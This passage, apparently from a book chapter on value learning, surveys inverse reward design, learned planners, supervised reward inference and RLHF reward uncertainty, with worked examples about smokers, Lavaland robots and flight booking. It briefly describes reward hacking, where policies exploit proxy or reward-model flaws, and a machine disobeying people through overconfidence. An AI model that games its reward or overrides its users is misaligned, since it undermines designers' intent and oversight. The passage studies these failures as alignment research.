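When the person's goals are unknown, the learner first trains the planner on simulated agents that choose perfectly. It uses this planner to make a first guess at the person's rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting with an optimal planner is meant to ensure that it changes only as much as needed to account for the person's biases.

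Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward. One simulated person planned perfectly. Of the other five, one was naive about temptation, one was sophisticated about it, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a variant that made random errors. The learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour, and in the version with known goals it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them.

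The score is the share of the greatest possible true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. These averages come from the scores that Shah and colleagues report for each simulated person:

| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann-rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
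| Planner learned from known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but for people who made no random errors it did no better than assuming perfect choice. Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that success in these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals its location, so the learner can often succeed without understanding the bias.

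Known goals helped most with people who were subject to temptation and also made random errors. For the naive ones, the score was 98.5% with known goals and 75.8% when the learner instead started by assuming that people act optimally. The two scores were close for the other groups, though Shah had expected known goals to help much more.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from using an approximate planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For a person who plans perfectly, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the one learned from known goals scored 86.9%. The exact planner did much worse on people who made random errors. A fairer comparison for those people would use an exact planner that allows for such errors, but the published scores don't include one.

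The version with neither extra assumption illustrates the impossibility proof. For a person who plans perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly when the researchers rearranged the walls, compared with 62.0% for the version with known goals. Yet the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of moves but recovered almost all the reward. Though these accuracies are low partly because several moves are often equally good, the method that predicted best still inferred the worst rewards.

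### From behaviour straight to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect examples of behaviour with known rewards and train a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour, without modelling the planner. They presented a revised version at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

Their system has two parts. The first, f, turns several recordings of behaviour, T₁ to T_N, into a summary of the task. The second, g, takes that summary and a state S and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

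E[(g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)) − R(S))²]

which is the average squared difference between the predicted reward and the true one. The labelled states don't have to be states that the person visited.

The prediction that minimises this error is the average reward among everyone who behaves the same way. Suppose the training data contain many people who smoke every evening, of whom 68% value a cigarette at −3 and 32% at +3. The system would predict −1.08 (−3 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.32), and a machine that used this prediction would help every such smoker to quit. This is the best single policy for the group, but it is wrong for the 32% who value smoking.

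Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited training tasks their method becomes *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other method could do better on average from the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, that rewards vary without sudden jumps, and that the labelled states cover every situation the machine might enter. It also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so people have to express their goals in the same ways, and with the same frequencies, as before. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best fit, and the theorem doesn't specify how many tasks are enough.

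On Shah and colleagues' grids, a variant of the method scored close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people and always matched or beat the planner learned from known goals. It trained on 5,000 examples with known rewards and used another 2,000 to choose the best version of the network. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect the variant did better because it didn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, much of the loss in the earlier experiment came from the network rather than from using known goals.

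They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with behaviour that no one could mistake for skilled performance. In one condition the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. In another it merely reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A second program then learned to do the task from the inferred rewards. A score of 1 means that the hand or object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means that on average it got no closer than where it started:

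| Task | Behaviour the system saw | Score with inferred rewards | Score with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Circling the mirror image of the goal | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick up and place an object | Circling the mirror image of the goal | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pick up and place an object | Gesturing towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less on all three. Circling the wrong point did little harm because the error was consistent and the system learned from the training data how to reverse it.

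These results required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing. When the labels missed part of the state space, the second program sometimes found states where the inferred reward was high and the true reward was not. A more capable program would search more thoroughly for such states.

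Schwarzer and colleagues found that the system needed much less data when it predicted the position of the goal instead of a reward for every state. With 80 tasks, it scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for picking and placing. But this works only if the designers already know that the goal is a position. They could also label each state with the right action, but then the system could never do better than the people who supplied the labels.

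### How known goals get round the proof

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof places no restrictions on the planner. Once the learner knows that a Lunar Lander player wants to land between the flags, it can reject the explanation that the player wants to crash and always does the opposite of what they want.

That rules out the reversed explanation only for the known task. A planner could still work normally there and reverse the rewards everywhere else. Shah similarly told Filan that one planner can contain a separate rule for every environment, so the learner has to assume that the planner is reasonably simple. Shah and colleagues build in this assumption by using one neural network for all the tasks, since such networks tend to learn simple patterns.

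Simplicity helps more here than in the original problem, because a planner that reverses itself on unfamiliar tasks needs extra code to specify when to reverse. The learner now assumes that the planner works the same way on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, much as a physicist assumes that gravity will work tomorrow as it did today.

The version without known goals instead relies on the assumption that people are close to optimal. That is reasonable for someone crossing a grid, but it would lead the learner to conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

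Using known goals also requires a normative assumption, because someone has to decide what the person's goal was. In a simulation, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves. With real people, they assign a goal and assume that the person adopts it, but a player told to land between the flags may also want to finish quickly. Ghosal and colleagues describe giving someone a goal as having to "incept" a reward function into their head, and acknowledge that this may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators.

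Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. A second $1,000 may matter less to someone than the first, but two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one. We would then know how much more someone values a larger reward, as well as that they prefer it. However, this assumes that people value a chance of a prize in proportion to its probability, and in the Allais paradox many people don't.

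### When people err differently elsewhere

All these methods assume that the errors people make when their goals are known carry over to tasks where their goals are unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different kinds of task. For example, someone who is careful with money may still waste time.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well a fitted β carries over from one task to another when the person's errors come from a bias. For simulated short-sighted people, the best β was similar whatever the rewards were. For simulated optimists, it varied a lot with the rewards, so a value measured on one task could mislead the learner on the next. The Boltzmann-rational model fitted the behaviour of the most short-sighted people almost perfectly, but the learner still couldn't recover their rewards because nearly all the possible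 rewards fitted equally well.

People also change, but Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs about the game stay fixed. That is plausible for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward. It doesn't hold for a beginner, or for someone like the film viewer Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, who is still finding out what they like.

Help can change how people behave. In the Lunar Lander study, players took 18 actions per minute on their own and 84 with assistance. The program had learned their beliefs from unassisted play and still worked. But a method that needs new behaviour to resemble its training data is not guaranteed to work once its own advice has changed what people do. A machine that advised someone for years would face this problem continually.

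### From small goals to large ones

The cases where researchers can verify someone's goal will mostly be small tasks, such as reaching a square on a grid, because they can't verify in the same way what someone wants from a career or a marriage.

Even small cases where a person's goals are known can prevent a large mistake. Suppose a learner thinks that a person who wants to quit smoking would still smoke on half of the evenings when a pack is in reach, and that a happy smoker would do so on 98% of them. It starts out 68% confident that a particular smoker wants to quit. After the person smokes on ten such evenings in a row, that probability falls to about 0.3%.

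Now suppose the smoker has bet a friend $50 that they can go without biscuits, and the learner sees them give in nine times out of ten when biscuits are on the desk. If it assumes the same weakness for cigarettes, the same ten evenings leave the probability that the smoker wants to quit at about 48%. The evidence about biscuits keeps the learner from becoming confident in the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the smoker wants to quit. The estimate still depends on the 68% prior, which comes from a survey, so it relies on the premise that what smokers say expresses their values better than what they do. Nicotine may also be much harder to resist than biscuits.

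Researchers could test whether the method extends from small tasks to large ones by learning a person's errors on tasks that take minutes, then using what they learned to infer goals that take months. They would need cases where they can check the answer, such as studying for a particular exam. Each of these experiments instead trained and tested on tasks of about the same size, usually in the same game or grid. Success over months would make it more plausible that the method extends to years, but short tasks with one assigned goal would still reveal little about how a person acts when several of their own goals conflict.

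Shah and Filan discussed the extreme case, in which a camera follows someone through daily life. A learner that assumed people always choose perfectly would see the person fasten a seatbelt and eat cake, and might conclude that they mind dying in a car crash but not from an illness caused by eating cake. Knowing that immediate pleasure tempts people would help the learner avoid this mistake, although Filan objected that a person can care about a long life and still reasonably eat some cake.

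Shah no longer expects this kind of algorithm to matter much for aligning very capable AI, and thinks that watching people do a task would supply far less than a fifth of what a helpful system needs. A system asked to design a city, for example, might read about earlier cities, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who made the request.

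## Inverse reward design: treating instructions as evidence of intent

People can also tell a machine what they want, but they give instructions with particular situations in mind. A smoker who tells a household robot to buy a pack of cigarettes is probably thinking of the shop round the corner. If that shop is shut and the next one is thirty miles away, a robot that takes the instruction literally will still make the trip. The instruction is good evidence of what the smoker wants only in situations like the one they had in mind.

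*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. A *proxy reward* is the reward function a designer writes down. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) means inferring the true reward function, the one the designer has in mind, by treating the proxy as evidence about it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to fetch a pot of gold. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot later comes to some lava, it drives in because the proxy has no penalty for lava.

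Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's task with understanding speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, if Alice had tested the robot on a map with lava, the missing penalty would suggest that lava is harmless, since otherwise she would have seen the problem and corrected the proxy. But her map had no lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence either way.

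In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell describes inverse reward design as a partial defence against Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the goal. Test scores, for example, are a fair guide to intelligence until someone tries to maximise them. Hadfield-Menell expects any objective that people program directly into a machine to have this weakness.

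### Working back from the proxy

IRD needs a model of how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour on the training map, as judged by the true reward. As in maximum entropy IRL, a reward function gives a weight to each feature of a route, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability of a proxy, given true weights w and a training map M, is

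P(proxy | w, M) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

where φ lists the average features of the robot's routes when it follows the proxy on the training map, and w·φ is the value of that behaviour under the true weights. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with proxies as the options and β as the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(w | proxy, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)] × P(w)

The *normalising term* Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written. It depends on w, so the robot can't ignore it.

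Suppose the training map has two routes to a target worth 1, and each step costs 0.1. One route takes two steps and crosses one square of grass. The other takes four steps, all on dirt. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. The robot starts out thinking that a square of grass is equally likely to be worth −1 or 0. Suppose also that β is 5 and that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route:

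| True value of grass | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance that Alice's proxy leads to the dirt route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 98% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 27% |

Seeing the proxy raises the probability that grass is bad from 50% to about 79%. The dirt route is worth 0.6 in both rows, so the numerator is the same and only Z(w) differs. Z(w) is larger if grass is harmless, because Alice could then have done better with a different proxy.

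The normalising term also stops the robot from favouring true rewards that give every route a high value. If the target were worth 10, the dirt route would be worth 9.6 and the numerator would be much larger. But the grass route would also gain 9, so Z(w) would grow by the same factor and cancel the change.

Computing Z(w) is hard because there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot has to work out how it would behave under each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples proxies, plans a route for each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped.

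The second approximation sums over routes instead of proxies, as maximum entropy IRL does. In effect, the robot runs IRL as if Alice had demonstrated her proxy's behaviour β times. β is higher when the robot assumes Alice is a more reliable designer. In the example, β is five, so the robot counts five trips along the dirt and puts the probability that grass is bad at 89% instead of 79%.

### Planning with an unknown reward

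The calculation gives no information about lava. Every route on the training map crosses zero squares of it, so changing the value of lava changes neither the top of the fraction nor Z(w). The posterior for lava is therefore the same as the prior. Suppose the robot starts out with equal chances that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. On a new map it can reach the target in two steps by crossing one square of lava, or in six steps by going around:

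| Value of lava | Cross the lava | Go around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| +10 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Worst case | −9.2 | 0.4 |

A robot that maximises average reward over the possible reward functions crosses the lava, even though it is highly uncertain about the lava's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the spread of possible values has no effect. They therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

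The average is also very sensitive to the prior. If the robot gives −10 a probability of 37% and +10 a probability of 31%, crossing is worth only 0.2 on average, and even a robot that maximises the average goes around. Here, a little background knowledge about molten rock would make the robot go around, just as the cautious rule does.

### What to compare the worst case with

The cautious rule's choice depends on what the designer scores as zero. Suppose the robot scores each route by its advantage over crossing the lava. Crossing then always scores 0, while going around scores 9.6, −0.4 or −10.4. The worst case for going around is now −10.4, so the robot crosses, even though its beliefs haven't changed. If it instead scores each route by its advantage over going around, it goes around.

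Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three reference points with which the robot can compare each route. If it uses its starting position, it tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If it uses the average features from the training map, it tries to act as it would have acted on that map. It can also use all the other available routes. The training averages worked best in their tests, they think because the new maps resembled the old ones, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

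The robot can also look for the worst case either over a whole route or separately at each step. Checking each step is more pessimistic, because a different reward function can be the worst one each time, but it worked better in practice. The robot has only a limited sample of possible reward functions, and the sample is more likely to include one that penalises a particular terrain than one that penalises every risky terrain at once.

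*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops a worst-case rule for learners that have no prior. The evidence narrows the true reward only to a set of candidates, and the learner chooses the option whose largest possible loss across that set is smallest. For planning, this loss is regret. In the lava example, the largest regret from crossing is 9.6, if lava is terrible, and the largest regret from going around is 10.4, if lava is wonderful. A robot that minimises its largest regret therefore crosses the lava, but it would go around if the best possible value of lava were +9 instead of +10. Someone therefore has to decide whether guarding against the worst case means avoiding disaster or avoiding missed opportunities.

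Lazzati and Metelli's own algorithm has a narrower task: estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest values consistent with the feedback and returns the midpoint. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the possible values ran from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, while the true value was 0.39, and its error could not have exceeded 0.82. A learner that used an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback wasn't enough to determine which policy the person prefers.

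### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on simulated maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations and planned for the worst case, and they measured how often each robot entered lava. The test had four versions:

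| Version | What the robot can sense | How the literal robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The type of every square, including lava | The proxy's value for lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Hidden terrain, raw readings | 50 numbers for each square | A reward fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
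| Hidden terrain, classified | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier may mistake lava for the target |

IRD reduced trips into lava in both simple versions. In the reward hacking version, the proxy might reward only the second sensor's "target" reading. Rewarding the first sensor's reading instead would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the IRD robot treats both rewards as equally likely. It plans for the worst case, so it heads for a target that registers on both sensors.

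The versions with hidden terrain are more realistic, because a designer who forgets about lava won't build a lava detector. With raw readings, IRD worked about as well as in the simple versions, because many reward functions fit the behaviour on the training map and some of them happen to penalise readings like those from lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, because it reduced each square to a guess about dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it. This removed much of the evidence that lava was unusual.

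These results show that the inference can work without a list of possible dangers. However, the researchers chose the proxies themselves, so the experiments didn't test how real designers err. The score also counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava.

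### Combining proxies from different situations

Designers usually test a reward function in several environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward and on its own environment, so the learner can multiply the evidence from all of them:

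P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, M₁) × … × P(proxy N | w, M_N)

Proxy rewards with very different numbers may still be consistent with the same true reward. Suppose a robot has to pass a vase, and each extra step reduces its reward by 0.1. In a small room, avoiding the vase takes two extra steps, and Alice sets the penalty for passing close to it at 5, so the robot goes around. In a large room, avoiding it takes eight extra steps, and she sets the penalty at 0.5, so the robot passes close by. Her two penalties differ by a factor of ten, but the robot's behaviour in both rooms fits any true penalty between 0.2 and 0.8.

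Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people programming a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase, a table and a person. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of the gain could have come from IRD itself, so they also applied IRD to the single reward. This improved the results, but the separate proxies still did significantly better.

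Across a wider range of problems, the advantage fell to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was greatest when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was no longer significant. The participants also had an easier job than real designers, because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. The study therefore tested how well people can put a known goal into numbers, but not how well they can work out what the goal is.

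### When two sources contradict each other

Sometimes two sources of evidence conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation. If one method infers her preferences from what she says and another from what she eats, at least one must be confidently wrong, and multiplying their probabilities together can make the result worse.

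Suppose her words suggest that she values toast 3 units more than cake, and her choices suggest that she values it 3 units less. If the learner treats each figure as the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it estimates that the difference is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The learner is now almost certain that she doesn't care which she eats, although neither her words nor her choices suggested this.

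Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the learner to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, *multitask inverse reward design*, takes two reward functions and simulates actions in which a random share follows one and the rest follow the other. It then uses IRL to find a single reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different shares gives a range of candidates. They prove that following any candidate is at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original reward functions.

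Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward function gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta. Neither would lead the robot to make pasta, so it makes dough, which it can then turn into cake or toast. A more cautious version of the method also allows for the possibility that both sources may have overrated their favourite, in which case pasta would be best, so the robot leaves the flour alone. They find that the more the learner trusts what its sources agree on, the less it can allow for a mistake they share, and that this trade-off is unavoidable.

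The smoker who says "I want to quit" and then lights a cigarette presents the same conflict. A helper using this method would leave open whether the smoker's words or actions better express their values. That avoids a rash mistake, but the helper still needs a normative assumption to choose between them. Asking the smoker again would only give the learner more statements, which it already has plenty of.

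### Asking the designer

When a person's answers are reliable, asking can be worth much more than caution. In the lava example, crossing is worth 0.8 on average and going around is worth 0.4. If the robot could ask Alice what lava is worth, it would go around if she said −10 and cross otherwise, for an average of (0.4 + 0.8 + 10.8)/3 = 4. That is 3.2 more than crossing without asking, as much as the robot would gain by saving 32 steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the main use of IRD's uncertainty.

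But a machine can ask too many questions, so a useful system has to choose them well. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell recalls Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft put into Word in the 1990s. It always went away when told to, but it kept offering to help, and people found it so annoying that it became a joke among computer scientists.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the machine ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because the program never picked one by mistake. Her finished proxy shows only that the $7 flight is best. The machine therefore asks her to choose between a reward function that picks a $6 overnight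 flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, even though she would buy neither flight if the $7 one were available.

Asking a designer to compare inferior options can reveal far more about her preferences than asking only for her favourite. If she always answers correctly, naming her favourite of five reward functions picks out one of five possibilities, whereas comparing them in pairs can identify her full ranking from 120 possibilities.

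The machine picks the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the true reward were known

If the machine thinks that two answers are equally likely and that Alice's true reward determines which one she gives, asking her provides one bit of information about that reward. If she would answer by tossing a coin whatever her true reward, the machine is just as unsure of her answer but learns nothing about the reward from it.

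In simulations with flights and grid maps, asking as few as five small random questions led to less regret than ordinary IRD, and questions chosen for their information gain reduced regret further. These tests were favourable because the simulated designers erred in exactly the way the learner assumed. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the value of something absent from the training environment. If the training set has no overnight flights, reward functions that differ only on overnight flights all pick the same flight, so Alice has no differing choices to compare.

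The machine can get around this by proposing new environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has it look for an environment in which it would learn the most about the true reward from the designer's answer. The designer then revises the proxy to work there too. In a simulated driving task, one of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated it as easy, but the current proxy made the car crash there.

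He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards over four rounds. The resulting cars committed fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than cars whose rewards the experts designed using random situations or the ones that looked hardest. But the machine can only propose situations that its simulator can produce, so it could show Alice lava only if someone had already thought to include lava in the simulator.

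Designers may also struggle to attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations instead of a written proxy. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might steer it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. A method from the group's earlier work can detect this from the demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about the person, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the teacher two movements that differ mainly in their distance from the person, explains what it is unsure about, and asks which is better.

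In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved its performance by 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method of choosing questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped, and helped more together. People found the explained questions easier to answer but did not clearly prefer them. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with the other features.

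That participant had noticed a real weakness. In some of the simulations, performance rose during the first few explained questions and then fell, because the answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to weigh it against the other features. The user study also gave the robot a correct list of the features the teaching had missed. If the robot wrongly decides that the laptop was neglected, it discards good evidence and has to ask for it again.

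### Uncertain rewards in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is a proxy reward, learned from data instead of written by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking in these systems as decision-making under misspecification. A reward model can fit people's comparisons well and still give high scores to repetitive or long-winded answers that people dislike. It has to be reliable both for the answers people have compared and for those that training leads the language model to produce.

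One response is to penalise uncertain scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The more answers it writes, the more likely it is that one of them fools the reward model. The proposed remedy is to use

cautious score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, an ordinary answer with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 beats a strange one with a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. The uncertainty is supposed to be high for answers unlike the ones on which the reward model is reliable, just as the IRD robot is unsure about terrain that wasn't on the training map.

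Average and worst-case planning are the two ends of a single scale, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Their cautious formula replaces an uncertain reward r with

−τ × ln(average of exp(−r/τ))

where a smaller τ means more caution. (They write β for τ, which here already stands for a designer's reliability.) Applied to the route across the lava, the formula gives these values:

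| τ | Value of crossing the lava | Choice, if going around is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.8 (the average) | Cross |
| 100 | 0.47 | Cross |
| 10 | −2.3 | Go around |
| 1 | −8.1 | Go around |
| Close to 0 | −9.2 (the worst case) | Go around |

The formula doesn't determine how cautious to be, and it is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which studies navigation, argues that a model's own uncertainty is not a safety signal by default. The same applies to a language model's uncertainty about its next word. Developers should check whether the uncertainty predicts actual harm before relying on it. IRD has an advantage because its uncertainty comes from a record of where the designer tested the proxy, whereas a neural network trained without examples of lava may classify it as grass with high confidence.

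### Rewards the learner never considers

IRD can't infer a reward function that its designers left out of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use reward functions that add up weighted features, and they warn that this would probably fail if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Any fixed weight on redness that penalised lava would also penalise a red carpet.

Mindermann and colleagues tested a learner that considered only weighted sums of features when the true reward depended on combinations of them. The learner became confident but still had high regret in new environments. The evidence had ruled out most of the candidate rewards, but all of the candidates were wrong. A cautious planner would not have helped much, because it guards only against rewards to which the learner still assigns substantial probability.

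In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a related result. A machine that assumes people care about only a few things becomes too sure of what they want and disobeys them more often than it should. Since people can rarely list everything they care about, Hadfield-Menell concludes that such a machine should give more weight to what they tell it and less to its own estimates.

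### Designers who make the same mistake every time

IRD also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as future work. Their model handles a designer who forgets something that wasn't on the training map, but not a designer who overlooks something that was on it.

Suppose, on the earlier map with the dirt and grass routes, that Alice actually wants the robot to keep off the grass. She watches only how quickly it reaches the target, so she writes a proxy that sends it across the lawn. A robot with β = 5 assumes she saw the damage and accepted it, so its probability that grass is bad falls from 50% to about 2%. The robot would have stayed cautious if there had been no grass on the map.

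More fundamentally, IRD has the same gap that Armstrong and Mindermann found in learning from behaviour. A designer who wanted the robot to fail, but always wrote the proxy worst suited to that goal, would write the same proxy as a designer who wanted it to succeed and wrote the best one. IRD excludes the first designer by assuming that people are fairly good at getting the behaviour they want in the situations they test. This is reasonable for an engineer who watches a robot cross a map, sees what it does wrong and tries again.

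Treating instructions as evidence of intent is less reasonable for the smoker. IRD would stop the robot from driving thirty miles for cigarettes, because that trip is unlike anything the smoker had in mind. But on an ordinary evening the smoker asks for a pack, smokes it, and leaves the instruction unchanged. The robot would interpret this as a designer testing a proxy many times and being satisfied with it. The instruction can come from the same craving that leads to the smoking, yet IRD would treat it as good evidence that the smoker wants to smoke.

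## Evidence beyond choices: reasoning, words and links between values

A smoker's purchases and requests can look the same whether they come from a craving or from a considered choice, so a learner needs other evidence to tell these apart. Researchers have tried using the reasoning behind a decision, what people say, how one value supports another, and people's judgements of outcomes. Each source still requires normative assumptions, though different ones.

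### How a person reaches a decision

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a third king, two tens, a queen and a seven. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means matching the bet and comparing cards.

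Alice may call because she wants the money and thinks her cards will win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write the two explanations as short programs. The money program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The love program estimates the same chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Here is what each would do in four kinds of hand:

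| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Money program | Love program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Strong | Hesitant | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Hesitant | Fold | Fold |

Watching more hands would also separate these two programs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour. Reading the program gives the answer after one hand, and could also rule out some explanations that fit everything a person does. If the smoker's decisions involve weighing health against pleasure, for example, the smoker isn't just following a routine on which their rewards have no effect.

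It is hard to know what the parts of a program mean, which philosophers call the *symbol grounding* problem. Suppose the love program computes the number 0.3 from Bob's confidence. If this is Alice's chance of winning, she expects to lose and calls anyway, so she wants Bob to win. If it is Bob's chance of winning, she thinks he is bluffing and calls to win the money. The code, the number and the call are the same in both cases. A programmer's variable names can help show which meaning is right, but brains don't have variable names.

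Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, but they still face this problem. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a *probe*, a simple formula that calculates a number from a model's internal activity. The number predicted two models' preferences on new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. But it also separated true statements from false ones, so it might measure either preference or something broader that includes both preferring a task and accepting a statement.

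*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines whether a language model's bad moves in a grid world come from false beliefs, unsuitable preferences or a failure to act on either. It uses probes to identify the model's beliefs about its situation, but it infers the model's preferences from its moves, using inverse reinforcement learning with β set to 1. The inferred preferences therefore depend on an error model, as they would with a person.

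A perfect reading of the smoker's brain could rule out a random slip or a false belief about the risks, but someone would still have to assume that the resolution at breakfast expresses the smoker's values better than the craving at nine in the evening.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

*Inverse planning* infers a person's goals and beliefs by finding which ones would make their actions sensible. Evans and colleagues' model of the donut shops works this way. Researchers usually have to list the possible goals and actions by hand, which limits these models to small, artificial settings. A language model can generate these lists instead.

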